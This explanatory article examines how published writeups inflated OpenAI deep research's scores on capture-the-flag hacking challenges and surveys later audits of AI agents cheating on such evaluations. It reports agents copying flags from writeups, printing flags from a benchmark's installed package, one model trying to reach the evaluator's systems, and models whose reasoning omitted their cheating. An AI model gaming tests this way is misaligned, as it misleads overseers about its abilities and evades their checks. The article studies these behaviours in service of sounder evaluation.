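# OpenAI's 2025 finding that published solutions inflated deep research's scores on hacking challenges

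## Capture-the-flag tests and how their answers leak

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a hacking exercise in which the solver must recover a secret string of text, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable computer system. People solve these challenges in competitions and security courses. AI developers also give them to language models to estimate how well a model could find and exploit weaknesses in real systems.

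In February 2025 OpenAI reported the results of such a test on deep research, its web-browsing agent, in the *Deep Research System Card*, the safety report published alongside the agent. The agent solved more challenges with web access than without it, but OpenAI found that in many attempts it had come across solutions that human players had posted online. Without those attempts, the success rate on the hardest group of challenges fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, which is within the margin of error of the score without browsing.

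### Challenges, flags and writeups

In a typical competition, teams work through separate challenges and earn points for the flags they submit. Universities, security companies, government bodies and hobby clubs all host these events, according to *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which presents 40 professional-level challenges for testing language models. The fastest time by a human team ranges from two minutes on the easiest of these challenges to almost 25 hours on the hardest.

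OpenAI sorts its challenges into five categories:

- Web: the flag sits on a machine that runs vulnerable software, and the solver must break in through a service exposed to the network.
- Reverse engineering: the solver receives a program and must work out how it operates in order to find the weakness that leads to the flag.
- Binary and network exploitation (players write "pwn"): the solver must find inputs that make a running program misbehave and give up the flag.
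- Cryptography: the organisers hand over an encrypted flag, or a remote system guards the flag with a flawed use of encryption.
- Miscellaneous: everything else, from general problem-solving to advanced security techniques.

Many competitions also have a forensics category, as does *Cybench*. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes forensics as reconstructing past activity from disk images, logs and similar traces.

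After a competition, players often publish writeups, which are accounts of how they solved particular challenges. A writeup usually includes the player's commands or script, and often the flag itself. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) calls the competitions a crucial component of cybersecurity education, and beginners can learn a lot from writeups of challenges they failed to solve. A team that shared its solution during the contest would give away its lead, but once the scores are final, players can share their solutions without helping their rivals and show their skill by doing so. These writeups form a large public archive of worked answers, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse old challenges as a test.

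### An invented example

Suppose a competition includes a web challenge called Night Desk. The organisers give players the address of a small hotel-booking site and its source code, and tell them that the flag appears on the manager's page.

A visitor who logs in as a guest receives a cookie, a short text that the browser sends back with every later request. The cookie contains the words "user=guest" and a signature, which the server computes from those words and a secret key. If the visitor changes "guest" to "manager", the signature no longer matches and the server refuses the request.

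In the intended solution, the solver learns from the source code that the server saves a nightly backup of its settings in a folder that anyone can open, then downloads the backup and finds the secret key in it. With the key, the solver computes a valid signature for "user=manager" and sends the forged cookie. The server then returns the manager's page, which contains flag{never-back-up-the-keys}. This requires reading code, noticing that a public backup is a problem, understanding what the key does, and writing a few lines of code.

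The shortcut is to search the web for "Night Desk CTF writeup", open a blog post by a team that took part, and copy the flag from the end without visiting the hotel site. The marking program compares the submitted string with the correct one, so it awards the same mark whether the solver found the flag or copied it. If the organisers replaced the flag before reusing the challenge, copying the old one would fail, but following the steps in the blog post would still produce the new flag within minutes.

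Real challenges can be built in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues give an example from the HKCert competition, in which a file exposes a username and password and a programming error lets the solver bypass a one-time code. Players receive the site's files containing a dummy flag, while the true flag exists only on the server, so a solver has to carry out the attack to get it unless someone has posted it elsewhere.

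### Deep research and the risk levels

Deep research carries out multi-step research on the internet and writes up what it finds. OpenAI announced it in *Introducing deep research* (2025) and offered it first to subscribers of ChatGPT's Pro plan. It used an early version of o3, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained this version further for browsing by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The tasks taught it to search, click, scroll and interpret files, and to combine material from many websites to find specific information. Another model graded its answers against known solutions or a marking scheme.

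Deep research is meant to look things up, and OpenAI had rewarded the model for finding specific facts online, so it was well equipped to find a CTF writeup.

OpenAI tested two versions of deep research. The pre-mitigation model, which it kept for research, lacked the product's additional safety training. The post-mitigation model was released to users, and OpenAI's analysis of looked-up solutions is about this version.

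The CTF test was meant to help place the model on a scale of risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four risk levels, which the company applied separately to cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The cybersecurity levels were as follows.

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers, if at all, only with work such as translation or data analysis, and cannot meaningfully carry out parts of a cyber operation |
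| Medium | Makes human operators markedly more productive (for example, saves more than half their time) at key tasks such as turning a known exploit into an attack |
| High | With tools but without human help, develops working demonstrations of high-value exploits against well-defended targets, or carries out whole operations of this kind from a detailed plan |
| Critical | With tools but without human help, finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in any software, or devises and executes new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal alone |

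OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation rating was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was High or lower. Deep research received a Medium rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI changed the scale in April 2025 with version 2 of the framework, *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that only two thresholds remain, High and Critical.

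None of the four definitions mentions capture-the-flag (CTF) tests, but OpenAI uses what it calls indicators to translate test results into likely risk levels. When a model's score reaches or nears an indicator threshold, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and decides on the rating. An inflated CTF score could therefore contribute to a stricter rating than the model's skill deserves.

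### How OpenAI ran the test

OpenAI used over 100 publicly available challenges. Each came with a working environment and at least a rough solution guide, so the testers knew it could be solved. An in-house cybersecurity expert judged whether each challenge required high-school, collegiate or professional skills. This measure of difficulty is more subjective than the one in Zhang and colleagues' *Cybench*, which uses the time the first human team took to solve each challenge.

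OpenAI also required "non-trivial" exploitation for all the collegiate and professional challenges and most of the high-school ones. The solution had to chain together two or more steps, and copying a textbook example could not be enough. Night Desk would probably meet the requirement for chained steps. The rule keeps out challenges that are too easy, but it doesn't protect against writeups, which give every step in order.

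The model worked on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with common hacking tools. Connecting software let it use those tools and run commands much as a person would. OpenAI ran 16 rollouts, or complete attempts, per challenge. In its test of an earlier model, o1, OpenAI (2024) had allowed 12 attempts, each with up to 60 rounds of tool use.

OpenAI ran deep research both with and without browsing. For the runs without browsing, the testers pre-downloaded any software packages that a solution needed and checked that every challenge was still solvable. Otherwise, a model could fail only because it couldn't install a program, which would make browsing look more useful than it was.

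The gap between the two scores is the browsing uplift, which can include legitimate help. Human security testers often look up documentation, and a model that reads the manual for an unfamiliar encryption library and then breaks the challenge has done what the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI gives an example from another part of its safety testing, a set of unpublished virology questions. Browsing raised scores on these questions because the model found useful information, even though the answers were not online. A gain from browsing therefore doesn't prove that the model looked up answers, and someone has to examine what it read to find out.

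### One attempt or twelve

OpenAI reports both pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@12, the chance that at least one of twelve attempts does. It compares pass@12 with its risk thresholds and uses pass@1 when analysing the looked-up solutions.

The difference can be large. Suppose that a model solves a particular challenge in one try out of ten, so that its pass@1 on that challenge is 10%. Each attempt fails with probability 0.9, and if the attempts are independent, all twelve fail with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself twelve times, which is about 0.28. The model therefore succeeds at least once about 72% of the time. In general, for a success probability p on each attempt:

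pass@12 = 1 − (1 − p)^12

The score for a whole test is the average of this figure over the challenges, and it depends on how the successes are spread among them. A model that solves each of ten challenges one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@12 of about 72%. If a model always solves one of the ten and never solves the others, both scores are 10%, because more attempts do not help it.

Pass@12 makes sense in a safety test because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. But repeated attempts also raise the chance of finding a published solution. If a model could not solve Night Desk at all but found the writeup in one attempt out of ten, its pass@12 would again be about 72%, even though none of that score would reflect hacking skill.

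It is not entirely clear how OpenAI calculated a figure for 12 attempts from 16 rollouts. It describes the result as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" but does not define the best set. If that means the best 12 of the 16, one success among the 16 would be enough, and the chance in the example would rise from 72% to about 81%.

### Two kinds of contamination

Researchers call a test contaminated when the model has had access to its answers. Until recently this nearly always meant training contamination, where the model's training data includes the test's questions or answers. The usual precautions are to filter the test out of the training data or to choose questions newer than the data. Zhang and colleagues took the second approach. All their challenges come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and nearly half appeared after the training cutoffs of most of the models they tested.

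Using a recent test doesn't prevent answers from leaking if the model can search the web during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They define search-time contamination as an agent's search returning material that gives clues to an answer because it derives from the test itself. In one of their examples, an agent worked out its own answer to an exam question, then found a copy of the exam with the official answers on a public data-sharing site and gave the official answer.

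Search-time contamination gets worse as people publish more about a test, even if the model stays the same. It is also easier to investigate than contamination from training data, because researchers can see which pages the model opened in the record of a rollout, but can't tell from its output everything it absorbed in training. Both kinds can affect the same test. If writeups of OpenAI's challenges were in the training data, the score without browsing would also be too high, and comparing runs with and without browsing would not reveal the contamination from training.

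Deciding which rollouts are contaminated takes judgment. A rollout is clearly contaminated when the model browses published solutions and takes the flag directly from one. OpenAI considers other cases less obvious. The model may come across part of a writeup, or the challenge's source code, without searching for a solution. It may also search for a solution but find only writeups of different challenges, which OpenAI says should not count as contamination.

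That last case shows that OpenAI's criterion is what the model obtained, not what it was trying to do. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead distinguish three grades of contamination by severity. The mildest covers searches that return addresses pointing to the test, such as a page with its name, even if the agent doesn't open the page. The next covers documents that contain the question or its specific context but no answer, and the most serious covers pages with both the question and the answer. Under this scheme, a search for a Night Desk writeup could count as mild contamination even if the agent never opened one.

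Their results suggest that the middle grade is hard to interpret. On one set of medical exam questions, the agent they studied most closely was right 97.5% of the time when it retrieved the answer, 61.7% when it retrieved the question's context but no answer, and 84.4% when the search results merely pointed towards the test. Reading the context probably didn't make the agent worse. More likely, the questions in these groups differed in difficulty, although Wang and colleagues assume for their comparison that they did not.

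How much such a find helps in a CTF depends on the challenge. A blog post that mentions Night Desk's public backup folder gives away half of the exploit even if it omits the flag. Every player receives the site's source code at the start, so finding it online helps only if that copy contains the real flag instead of the dummy.

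## OpenAI's comparison with and without the looked-up solutions

Web access raised the post-mitigation model's score at every level of difficulty. OpenAI reported these pass@12 scores:

| Challenges | Without browsing | With browsing | Browsing uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 10 points |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 36 points |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 23 points |

The model scored much higher on the hacking challenges when it could browse the web, but in many rollouts it used published solutions. An attacker facing a new target would have no such solution to look up, so the higher scores may overstate how much browsing improves the model's hacking.

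The pre-mitigation model would have been less suitable for this comparison. OpenAI had adjusted that model's settings and tools to improve its results without browsing, but made no such change for the runs with browsing.

### Scores after filtering

OpenAI removed the rollouts in which the model had found hints or flags in writeups and recalculated the success rate for the remaining ones, this time as pass@1.

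| Challenges | With browsing, all rollouts | With browsing, contaminated rollouts removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% | 3.8 points |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39% | 17.8 points |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% | 11.9 points |

The metric changed because some challenges had fewer than twelve usable rollouts left. The standard estimate of pass@k shows why this matters. *MLE-bench* (2024), which presents OpenAI's test of machine-learning engineering, gives it for a task with n attempts, c of them successful:

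pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the chance of picking only failures. The formula requires at least k attempts. With 16 rollouts per challenge, at least one challenge must have lost five or more of them.

A reader needs the pass@1 scores without browsing to judge whether browsing still helped after the filtering. OpenAI plots these scores in a chart but doesn't give them in its text, where it states only that they are within the margin of error of the filtered scores. The pass@12 scores can't replace them, because a pass@12 of 47% on the professional challenges is consistent with a pass@1 anywhere from about 5% to 47%, depending on how the successes are spread.

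OpenAI words its conclusion cautiously: the model "may not be meaningfully improving its cyber capabilities by browsing", and the uplift comes mainly from contamination.

### How many rollouts were contaminated

OpenAI does not say how many rollouts it removed, but the scores set a minimum. Call the overall success rate R, the success rate of the clean rollouts r, the success rate of the contaminated ones s, and the contaminated share f. Then:

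R = f × s + (1 − f) × r, and so f = (R − r) / (s − r)

The share of contaminated rollouts is smallest if all of them succeeded (s = 100%). That minimum is (29.6 − 17.7) / (100 − 17.7), or about 14%, for professional challenges, about 29% for collegiate ones and about 9% for high-school ones. If only 80% of the contaminated rollouts succeeded, the shares rise to 19%, 43% and 18%, respectively.

OpenAI did not report these percentages, which are calculated from its published scores. The calculation assumes that OpenAI pooled all the rollouts at each level instead of averaging the success rates of individual challenges.

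By the same arithmetic, at least about half of the successes at both the collegiate and the professional level, and at least 15% at the high-school level, involved a hint or a flag from a writeup. Some of those rollouts might have succeeded without it.

The contaminated rollouts were probably concentrated on certain challenges, with the model finding writeups repeatedly for some and rarely or never for others. If 14% of rollouts on every professional challenge had succeeded after finding a writeup, at least one attempt in twelve would have done so about 85% of the time, and pass@12 would have been at least that high. The reported figure is 70%.

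### How filtering can distort the score

Removing the runs in which the model found a writeup gives a fair estimate only if those runs are otherwise similar to the rest.

Suppose the model makes 100 runs with web access. In 20 runs, it would succeed without a writeup, perhaps with help from ordinary documentation. In 30 runs, it finds a writeup, and the testers remove those runs. The filtered score depends on how many of the 20 were removed.

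| Capable runs that find a writeup | Successes among the 70 remaining runs | Filtered score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 20 | 29% |
| 6 of 20 | 14 | 20% |
| 9 of 20 | 11 | 16% |
| 15 of 20 | 5 | 7% |

The correct score is 20%, and the filter produces it only when capable runs find writeups as often as other runs do. If only stuck runs find them, the filter removes failures and the score is too high. If capable runs find them more often, the score is too low and can hide real uplift. For example, if the model scores 15% without browsing, legitimate reading adds 5 points. But if nine capable runs find a writeup instead of six, the filtered score is 16% and the uplift appears to be only 1 point.

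Both patterns are plausible for deep research. A model that is making no progress has more reason to search for the challenge by name, which would push the filtered score up. But a model that has already identified the weakness can write a more precise query, which may lead it to a writeup. Well-known challenges may also be easier for the model and more widely discussed online. These last two effects would push the filtered score down.

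The published scores do not show whether the runs that found writeups were mostly stuck or mostly capable of solving the challenges anyway. If they were mostly stuck, the filtered score was too high, and OpenAI's conclusion is stronger than it looks because browsing still showed no clear benefit. If they were mostly capable, the conclusion could be wrong.

Counting a run as a failure when the model may have looked up the solution, rather than excluding the run, at least avoids overstating the model's skill. The coding evaluation in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web access and commands that display a project's change history, which may contain the correct repair. Some agents can't be configured to follow the second rule, so if one of them uses a forbidden command and succeeds, the run counts as a failure.

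In the invented example, this rule gives 20% if only stuck runs find writeups and 5% if 15 capable runs do. It can therefore badly understate skill, but it can't overstate it as long as the testers catch every contaminated run. For OpenAI's professional challenges, the rule would give about 15%, using the minimum contaminated share from above. With browsing but without writeups, the model could have scored anywhere from about 15% to 29.6%, depending on how many of the removed successes it would have achieved anyway. The lower end would drop if the filter removed more than the minimum share.

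Filtering also changes the mix of challenges. Suppose that, without a writeup, a model solves one challenge in half its rollouts and another in a tenth, for an average of 30% over 16 rollouts of each. If the filter removes 12 rollouts of the easier challenge, the pooled success rate falls to 18%, although the model is no worse at either challenge. Averaging the two challenges' success rates would keep the score at 30%, unless one challenge lost all its rollouts. OpenAI does not say which method it used or whether any challenge lost all its rollouts.

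It also does not specify who or what read the transcripts, how partial hints were treated or how often the filter's decisions were wrong, though it gives examples of what should and should not count as contamination. A strict filter might remove a run because the model read a general article about the same kind of weakness. Reading of that kind is a legitimate benefit of browsing, so removing the run would make browsing look less useful. A lenient filter would leave some copied solutions in the score.

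### What the margin of error leaves open

OpenAI calculates its 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly resamples the recorded attempts at each challenge, recalculates the score and measures how much the results vary. By default, the list of challenges stays the same. OpenAI warns that this can make the intervals too narrow, especially when there are few attempts and the model almost always or almost never solves a challenge.

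Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always solves seven of a test's 40 challenges and never solves the other 33. Resampling its attempts always gives a score of 17.5%, so the interval has no width. Yet the score could easily differ on another 40 challenges of the same kind. Treating the challenges as a random sample gives a margin of roughly 12 points either way.

The appropriate margin of error depends on the claim. If the claim is only that browsing helped on these challenges, using the same ones in both conditions removes much of the uncertainty about difficulty, although the filter partly undoes this by changing the mix of challenges. A claim about the model's general hacking ability needs a wider margin, which makes a finding of no clear difference more likely.

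The phrase "within the margin of error of each other" is ambiguous. If it means that the two intervals overlap, the scores could still differ by a statistically significant amount. For example, two independent scores of 18% and 12%, each with a margin of error of 4 points, have intervals that overlap between 14% and 16%. But the margin of error for their difference is about 5.7 points, so the 6-point gap is statistically significant.

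A difference that is not statistically significant may still be large enough to matter. Suppose the professional score was 15% without browsing and 17.7% with filtered browsing, and the margin of error for the difference was 5 points. The data would then be consistent with anything from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 7.7 points, which would raise the 15% score by about half. To show that legitimate browsing adds little, OpenAI would have to choose the smallest gain that would matter and show that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

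### A comparison that would answer these doubts

A better test would block the writeups before the model starts, instead of removing runs afterwards. The same model would attempt the same challenges, with the same time and number of attempts, under three conditions: no web access, web access with solution pages blocked, and unrestricted web access. The gain from no access to blocked access would measure the web's legitimate help, and the further gain from unrestricted access would measure the effect of the writeups. Every run would count, whether or not the model looked for a solution. Resampling whole challenges, keeping each one's results under all three conditions together, would give a suitable margin of error.

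Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for coding in *BeyondSWE*, using 500 tasks from 246 software projects. They added web search and a page reader to an otherwise similar coding agent, and blocked the pages and commands that would have let it reach the original project and its solution. Most models improved, but unevenly.

In a related comparison, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex coding tool with its default prompt and with one that encouraged searching. The average score rose from 48.48 to 56.65. The gain was 19.4 points on problems in scientific software and only 0.1 on building a project from a written specification. Many of the tasks were chosen because they require outside information, so the size of the gain may not carry over to hacking challenges. But the comparison shows that web access can help considerably even when the answers aren't available.

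A blocklist can miss copies of a writeup at other addresses, so the testers would still have to read transcripts to see what got through. They should also check the runs without browsing. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that the test environment itself can leak a solution. In its own testing, agents found the answer to a *Cybench* challenge in a configuration file they could open. A similar leak in OpenAI's test would have raised the score without browsing and made the uplift from browsing look smaller.

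### Browsing made less difference in other tests

OpenAI also compared the post-mitigation model with and without browsing on coding and biology tests. The results look quite different from those on the CTF challenges.

| Test | Were the answers public? | Effect of browsing |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing faults in real software | Yes | None: 68% either way |
| MLE-bench: machine-learning competitions | Yes | None: 11% either way |
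| SWE-Lancer: freelance programming jobs | Possibly | Minimal, with a lower score on writing code |
| WMDP biology: multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | Yes | 3 points higher |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended: finding errors in laboratory procedures | Partly | 1 point higher, 28% against 27% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology | No | 4 points higher |
| Virology troubleshooting | No | Higher, but the text gives no size |

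The 4-point gain on the unpublished biology questions is larger than the gain on either published biology test in the table, so the size of a gain is a poor guide to contamination.

Public answers mattered a lot for CTFs but apparently not for coding. This may be partly because the tasks differ in how much work remains after an agent finds an answer. A flag is a single line of text, and a writeup gives the steps in order. In MLE-bench, an agent has to train a machine-learning model on the supplied data and submit its predictions, so a description of the winning method still leaves much to do.

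Two experiments in *MLE-bench* fit this explanation, although they concern training contamination and an older model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o won a medal in 8.5% of competitions with the original descriptions and in 8.4% with descriptions rewritten so that it would not recognise them. It also did no better on competitions whose winners' posts were more familiar to its underlying model. Copying code would be risky in any case, because the benchmark's rules disqualify submissions that are more than 60% similar to any of 50 leading public solutions.

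*ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety report on a later product of that name, describes a test in which the agent had to reproduce the results of published AI research papers. Browsing did not raise the agent's score, even though code from the papers was online.

SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain this way. Its tasks come from public software projects, where the code for the accepted fix is often available, and copying it could be enough to pass. Perhaps the model could usually make progress from the project's files and seldom needed to search. It might also have learned some fixes in training, or found them in the project's change history, which CAISI names as a source of leaks on this benchmark. In either case, browsing would have added little.

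Equal scores do not prove that the model never looked up a repair. OpenAI reports removing contaminated rollouts only for the CTF challenges, and for the coding tests it relies on the absence of uplift. Lookups on the coding tests could go unnoticed if they mostly concerned tasks the model would have solved anyway, or if the model lost as many successes to time spent browsing as it gained from lookups.

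## Later experiments and transcript audits of looked-up flags

OpenAI's result comes from one agent, one collection of challenges and a filter whose accuracy the company has not published. Other researchers have since studied how agents obtain flags, some by comparing an agent's scores with and without web access and others by reading transcripts to find where each flag came from.

### Adding web search to a hacking agent

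*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested D-CIPHER, an existing agent in which a planner hands tasks to an executor that runs commands, with and without an added web search tool. The test used 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. A challenge counted as solved if the agent succeeded in any of up to three attempts, each with a budget of about $3. The agent's success rate was 12.59% without search and 24.07% with it.

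The first figure averages the results of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent solved 68 of 540 combinations of model and challenge (180 challenges for each model). The second figure, 24.07%, matches 130 solves out of 540, but no whole number of solves out of 180 or 360. This implies that all three models took part in both conditions, in which case search added 62 solves.

Lee and colleagues found 71 cheating attempts in the logs. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a writeup it found. For a challenge called Insayne, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contains all the flags, and printed the one it needed.

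Subtracting the 71 attempts from the 130 solves would leave 59, fewer than the 68 without search. This is probably because the agent copied some flags for challenges it could have solved by itself, not because web search made it worse. The same selection problem affects OpenAI's filtered score. Lee and colleagues also don't report how many of the 71 attempts produced a solve. The lookups were numerous enough to account for the whole gain, but the experiment can't show how much of it would remain without them.

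The experiment also doesn't show how often the agent would look for solutions unprompted, because the new prompt required every plan to begin with a web search. Lee and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that human players usually start by searching for relevant techniques. During a competition, however, players can't find a writeup of a new challenge, because nobody has published one yet.

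Some of the agent's searches were legitimate. For a challenge called target_practice, it read general introductions to CTF techniques and then worked out the exploit. But the original agent solved the challenge without searching, so the reading may not have increased the number of challenges solved.

The three models date from 2024 and 2025 and solved few of these challenges unaided. A stronger model fails fewer challenges that a writeup could help it solve, so web search might not double the score of a 2026 model.

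### Two tests for memorised solutions

Lee and colleagues also tested for training contamination, using agents without the search tool. In one test, they added "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" to D-CIPHER's prompt. The combined success rate of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 13.6% (49 of 360) to 9.7% (35 of 360). They take this drop as a sign that many of the original solves relied on remembered solutions.

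The instruction could have lowered the score in other ways. Lee and colleagues meant it to leave ordinary security knowledge available, but a model that followed it literally would also avoid using what it had learned about ciphers or common programming errors. It is also unclear whether a model can ignore a memorised solution when instructed to. The difference is only 14 solves. If the two sets of results were independent, the margin of error for the 3.9-point drop would be about 4.7 points. The true margin is probably smaller because both versions attempted the same challenges, but Lee and colleagues report no interval.

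For the other test, they entered agents in five live competitions in July and August 2025. D-CIPHER and another agent, EnIGMA, solved an average of 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of the old ones. All six combinations of agent and model did better on the old set.

Memorised solutions may explain part of this gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder. The website CTFtime gives each competition a weight based on participation, results and votes, which players often use as a rough guide to difficulty. The weights averaged 39.6 for the live competitions and 31.6 for the old ones, but they apply to whole competitions and don't measure the difficulty of individual challenges. Lee and colleagues accept that they can't separate the two explanations.

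### How often agents look up flags

In December 2025, CAISI published an audit of its past runs on *Cybench*. It found three solves by GPT-5 and one by o3 that relied on flags or walkthroughs from the web, and none by the nine other models it lists. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs, searched them for the competition's flag prefix, and submitted the match.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI's overview of the audit, Hamin and Edelman report that these solves made up 0.3% of the *Cybench* runs and call this figure a lower bound. CAISI does not state the number of runs, which varied between models, but four cases at 0.3% would imply very roughly 1,100 to 1,600 runs.

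CAISI describes its method in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Three language models read each transcript alongside examples of cheating and the intended solution, then rated from 1 to 10 their confidence that cheating had occurred. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, after people had confirmed those in which the cheating succeeded. That makes false alarms unlikely among the four, but the reviewers could have missed other cases.

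CAISI's instructions at the time did not forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI suggests discarding rule-breaking runs if they are rare and automatically scoring them as failures if they are common.

The 0.3% is far below the minimum of 14% calculated earlier for OpenAI's professional challenges. Differences between the tests could explain the gap. OpenAI had trained deep research to browse, whereas CAISI's agents reached the web through general command-line and programming tools. CAISI's figure also combines many models, most of which never succeeded this way.

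The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. In July 2026 it reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope. An automated monitor searched the transcripts for such actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart:

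| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These attempts include searching for solutions online, attacking systems outside the task, and probing the test software for answers. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for solutions more than the other models did. AISI says its staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully in them. The rates therefore don't measure how much cheating raises scores. They are also lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed attempts.

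A third audit, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges from four benchmarks to see how agents had obtained the flags they recovered. The attempts used D-CIPHER with six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The audit's system, CTF-Abacus, divides a transcript into steps and finds the first real exploit and the first appearance of the flag. It counts the flag as verified if the exploit came first and the flag then came from the target.

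After excluding 47 unusable runs, Milner and colleagues had 1,056 recovered flags. The verified share ranged from 62% to 87% across the benchmarks, and was 72.9% overall. The other flags were mostly not lookups:

| How the agent obtained the flag | Flags |
|---|---|
| Carried out an exploit | about 770 |
| Worked it out in its reasoning, without an observed exploit | 115 |
| Read it where the environment exposed it | 151 |
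| Recalled it from training | 9 |
| Looked it up | about 8 |
| Other or unclear | 3 |

Milner and colleagues report 17 flags that were either recalled or looked up. Human reviewers classified nine as recalled, which leaves about eight lookups, or less than 1% of the recovered flags.

When Milner and colleagues counted only verified flags, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6%. These appear to be percentage points, because the agents recovered a flag in 76% of the usable runs and a verified flag in 55%. Looked-up flags account for only about 0.6 points of that drop. Much of the rest comes from the 115 flags that the agents worked out in their reasoning, which can take skill.

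The small number of lookups may not carry over to deep research, because Milner and colleagues used D-CIPHER's default configuration, without the search tool or the instruction to search first that Lee and colleagues had added.

In one of the lookups, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target of a *Cybench* web challenge because the target's network address did not work. It then opened the organisers' public code repository, found the writeup and obtained the flag without carrying out any of the steps against the target. In AISI's most serious case, a configuration error had made the test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

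In both cases the model took a shortcut when it could not solve the task as intended. If most lookups happen this way, OpenAI's filtered score is probably too high, but two cases are too few to tell whether they do.

### Automatic filters

Milner and colleagues also tried a much simpler detector than CTF-Abacus. The simpler detector found the command that first displayed the flag and used keywords to classify whether the agent had earned it. Its F1 was only 0.28.

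F1 combines two measures of a detector's accuracy. Precision is the share of the cases it marks that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it catches. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. The keyword detector marked 29.0% of the unverified flags and 28.2% of the verified ones. If it was meant to catch all 286 unverified flags, it found about 83 of them and wrongly marked about 217 verified ones. That is a precision of about 28% and a recall of 29%, which gives the reported F1. Marking the same number of flags at random would have done almost as well.

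The detector failed because the same command can be legitimate or a shortcut, depending on what came before. Listing the readable text in a program, for instance, is a normal step in reverse engineering, but it can also reveal a flag that the organisers left exposed.

OpenAI's filter was not necessarily as poor, because a visit to a page that contains the flag is easier to recognise than an exposed flag in a program file, and very few of the cases that Milner and colleagues examined were lookups. In the medical tests of Wang and colleagues, a language model checked whether retrieved pages contained the answer. On one question set, every case it marked was correct and it caught 83.3% of the cases that people had identified, for an F1 of about 0.91, but that set had only about ten such cases.

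A filter for looked-up flags also has to keep runs in which the agent used the web in ordinary ways. In cryptography challenges, for example, CAISI saw agents look up the factors of large numbers in a public database.

Asking the model what it did is also unreliable. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often omitted it. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of it in 40%. A filter therefore has to examine the commands the model ran and the pages they returned.

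Security researchers who rechecked 92 cases from CTF-Abacus without seeing its verdicts agreed with 93.5% of its verified solves and 86.7% of the cases where it had found no exploit, so even a careful reading leaves some doubt. A filter for lookups needs a similar check against human judgment, and its error rates should be published with the score.

### Search off, on and filtered

None of these studies of hacking agents repeats OpenAI's comparison of filtered browsing with no browsing. Lee and colleagues report scores with and without search but no filtered score, and the audits do not compare agents with and without web access. The closest equivalent is a June 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, which used medical questions.

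One study divides contamination into three grades: benchmark metadata leakage, question-context leakage and explicit answer leakage. It tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six question sets with search off and on, then grouped the questions by what the agent had retrieved.

In the table below, the "no leakage" column covers only questions where none of the three grades of leakage was detected. The last column, calculated from the published counts, covers all the questions but counts a question as wrong if the agent retrieved its answer.

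| Question set | Search off | Search on | Search on, no leakage | Search on, retrieved answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89% | 91% | 93% | 89% |
| MedMCQA | 72% | 87% | 90% | 64% |
| MMLU (medical) | 92% | 95% | 94% | 87% |
| MedXpertQA | 28% | 41% | 38% | 40% |
| HLE (149 questions) | 15% | 25% | 21% | 23% |
| Medbullets | 73% | 76% | 74% | 73% |

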